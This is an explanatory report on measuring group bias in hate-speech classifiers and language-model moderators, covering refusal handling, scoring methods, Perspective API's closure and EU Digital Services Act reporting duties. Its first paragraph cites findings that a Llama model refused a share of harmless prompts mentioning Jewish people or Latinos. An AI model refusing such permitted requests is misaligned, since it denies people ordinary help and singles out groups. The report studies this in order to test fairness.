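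How to count a refusal depends on what the site does when it gets no usable answer. If it holds the comment for review, a refusal has the same effect as a flag. Leaving refusals out is risky because they can be more common when the text mentions certain groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Those prompts were general requests, not classification tasks, so a tester needs to measure the refusal rate on the task being tested.

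A language model's answer has no built-in score, so testers often ask the model to state its confidence in its label from 0 to 1. To turn this into a hate score, they keep the number if the label is "hateful" and subtract it from 1 otherwise. A "harmless" label with 0.9 confidence therefore becomes a hate score of 0.1. But the stated confidence is generated text, and models tend to repeat a few round values. If half of the sentences score exactly 0.1, no threshold can separate those sentences from one another.

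A better score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, if the provider reveals them:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Google's guard model ShieldGemma works in a similar way. It takes a text and a written policy, and computes a score from the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the text violates the policy. If a model's provider hides these probabilities, the tester can ask the same question 20 times with random sampling switched on and use the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This costs 20 times as much and gives only 21 possible scores.

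### The closure of Perspective

Much of the evidence on identity terms comes from Perspective API, which still works in early December 2026 but closes at the end of the month. According to its closure notice, it stopped considering requests for access or higher quotas in February, so only people who already have access can still test it. At one query per second, the 3,728 sentences of HateCheck take about an hour and Dixon and colleagues' 77,000 templated sentences take about 21 hours.

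After that, nobody outside Google will be able to score a new sentence. This rules out new templates, identity swaps and any other test that changes the text to find the cause of a gap. Many older results were already impossible to repeat exactly, because Jigsaw had retrained the model and users could not request an earlier version.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Researchers can use them to compute each group's false-positive rate at any threshold if the original dataset has suitable labels. The archive contains only scores and record numbers, so users have to obtain the texts themselves, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Researchers also can't use the scores to confirm what an earlier version of the model did.

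Replacing Perspective with another classifier may not remove its biases. Detoxify, a widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. Some test sets use Perspective's scores as labels. If Perspective wrongly marked "I am a gay man" as toxic, a new classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Testers should therefore check that people, not Perspective, labelled the test set.

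### What EU law requires platforms to report

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online services, except small ones, to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated systems. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. The Act does not require platforms to report error rates by the group that a text mentions or the group its author belongs to.

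A platform can report a low overall error rate while treating one group badly, because errors on a small share of posts have little effect on the overall rate.

Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and to consider how their moderation systems affect those risks. A platform could include false-positive rates by group in this assessment, but the article doesn't require any particular measure. Article 40 gives approved researchers a right to request data from the same platforms. According to *Lost in Moderation*, this right doesn't cover moderation services from outside providers such as Jigsaw, so researchers still have to test those by sending them texts.
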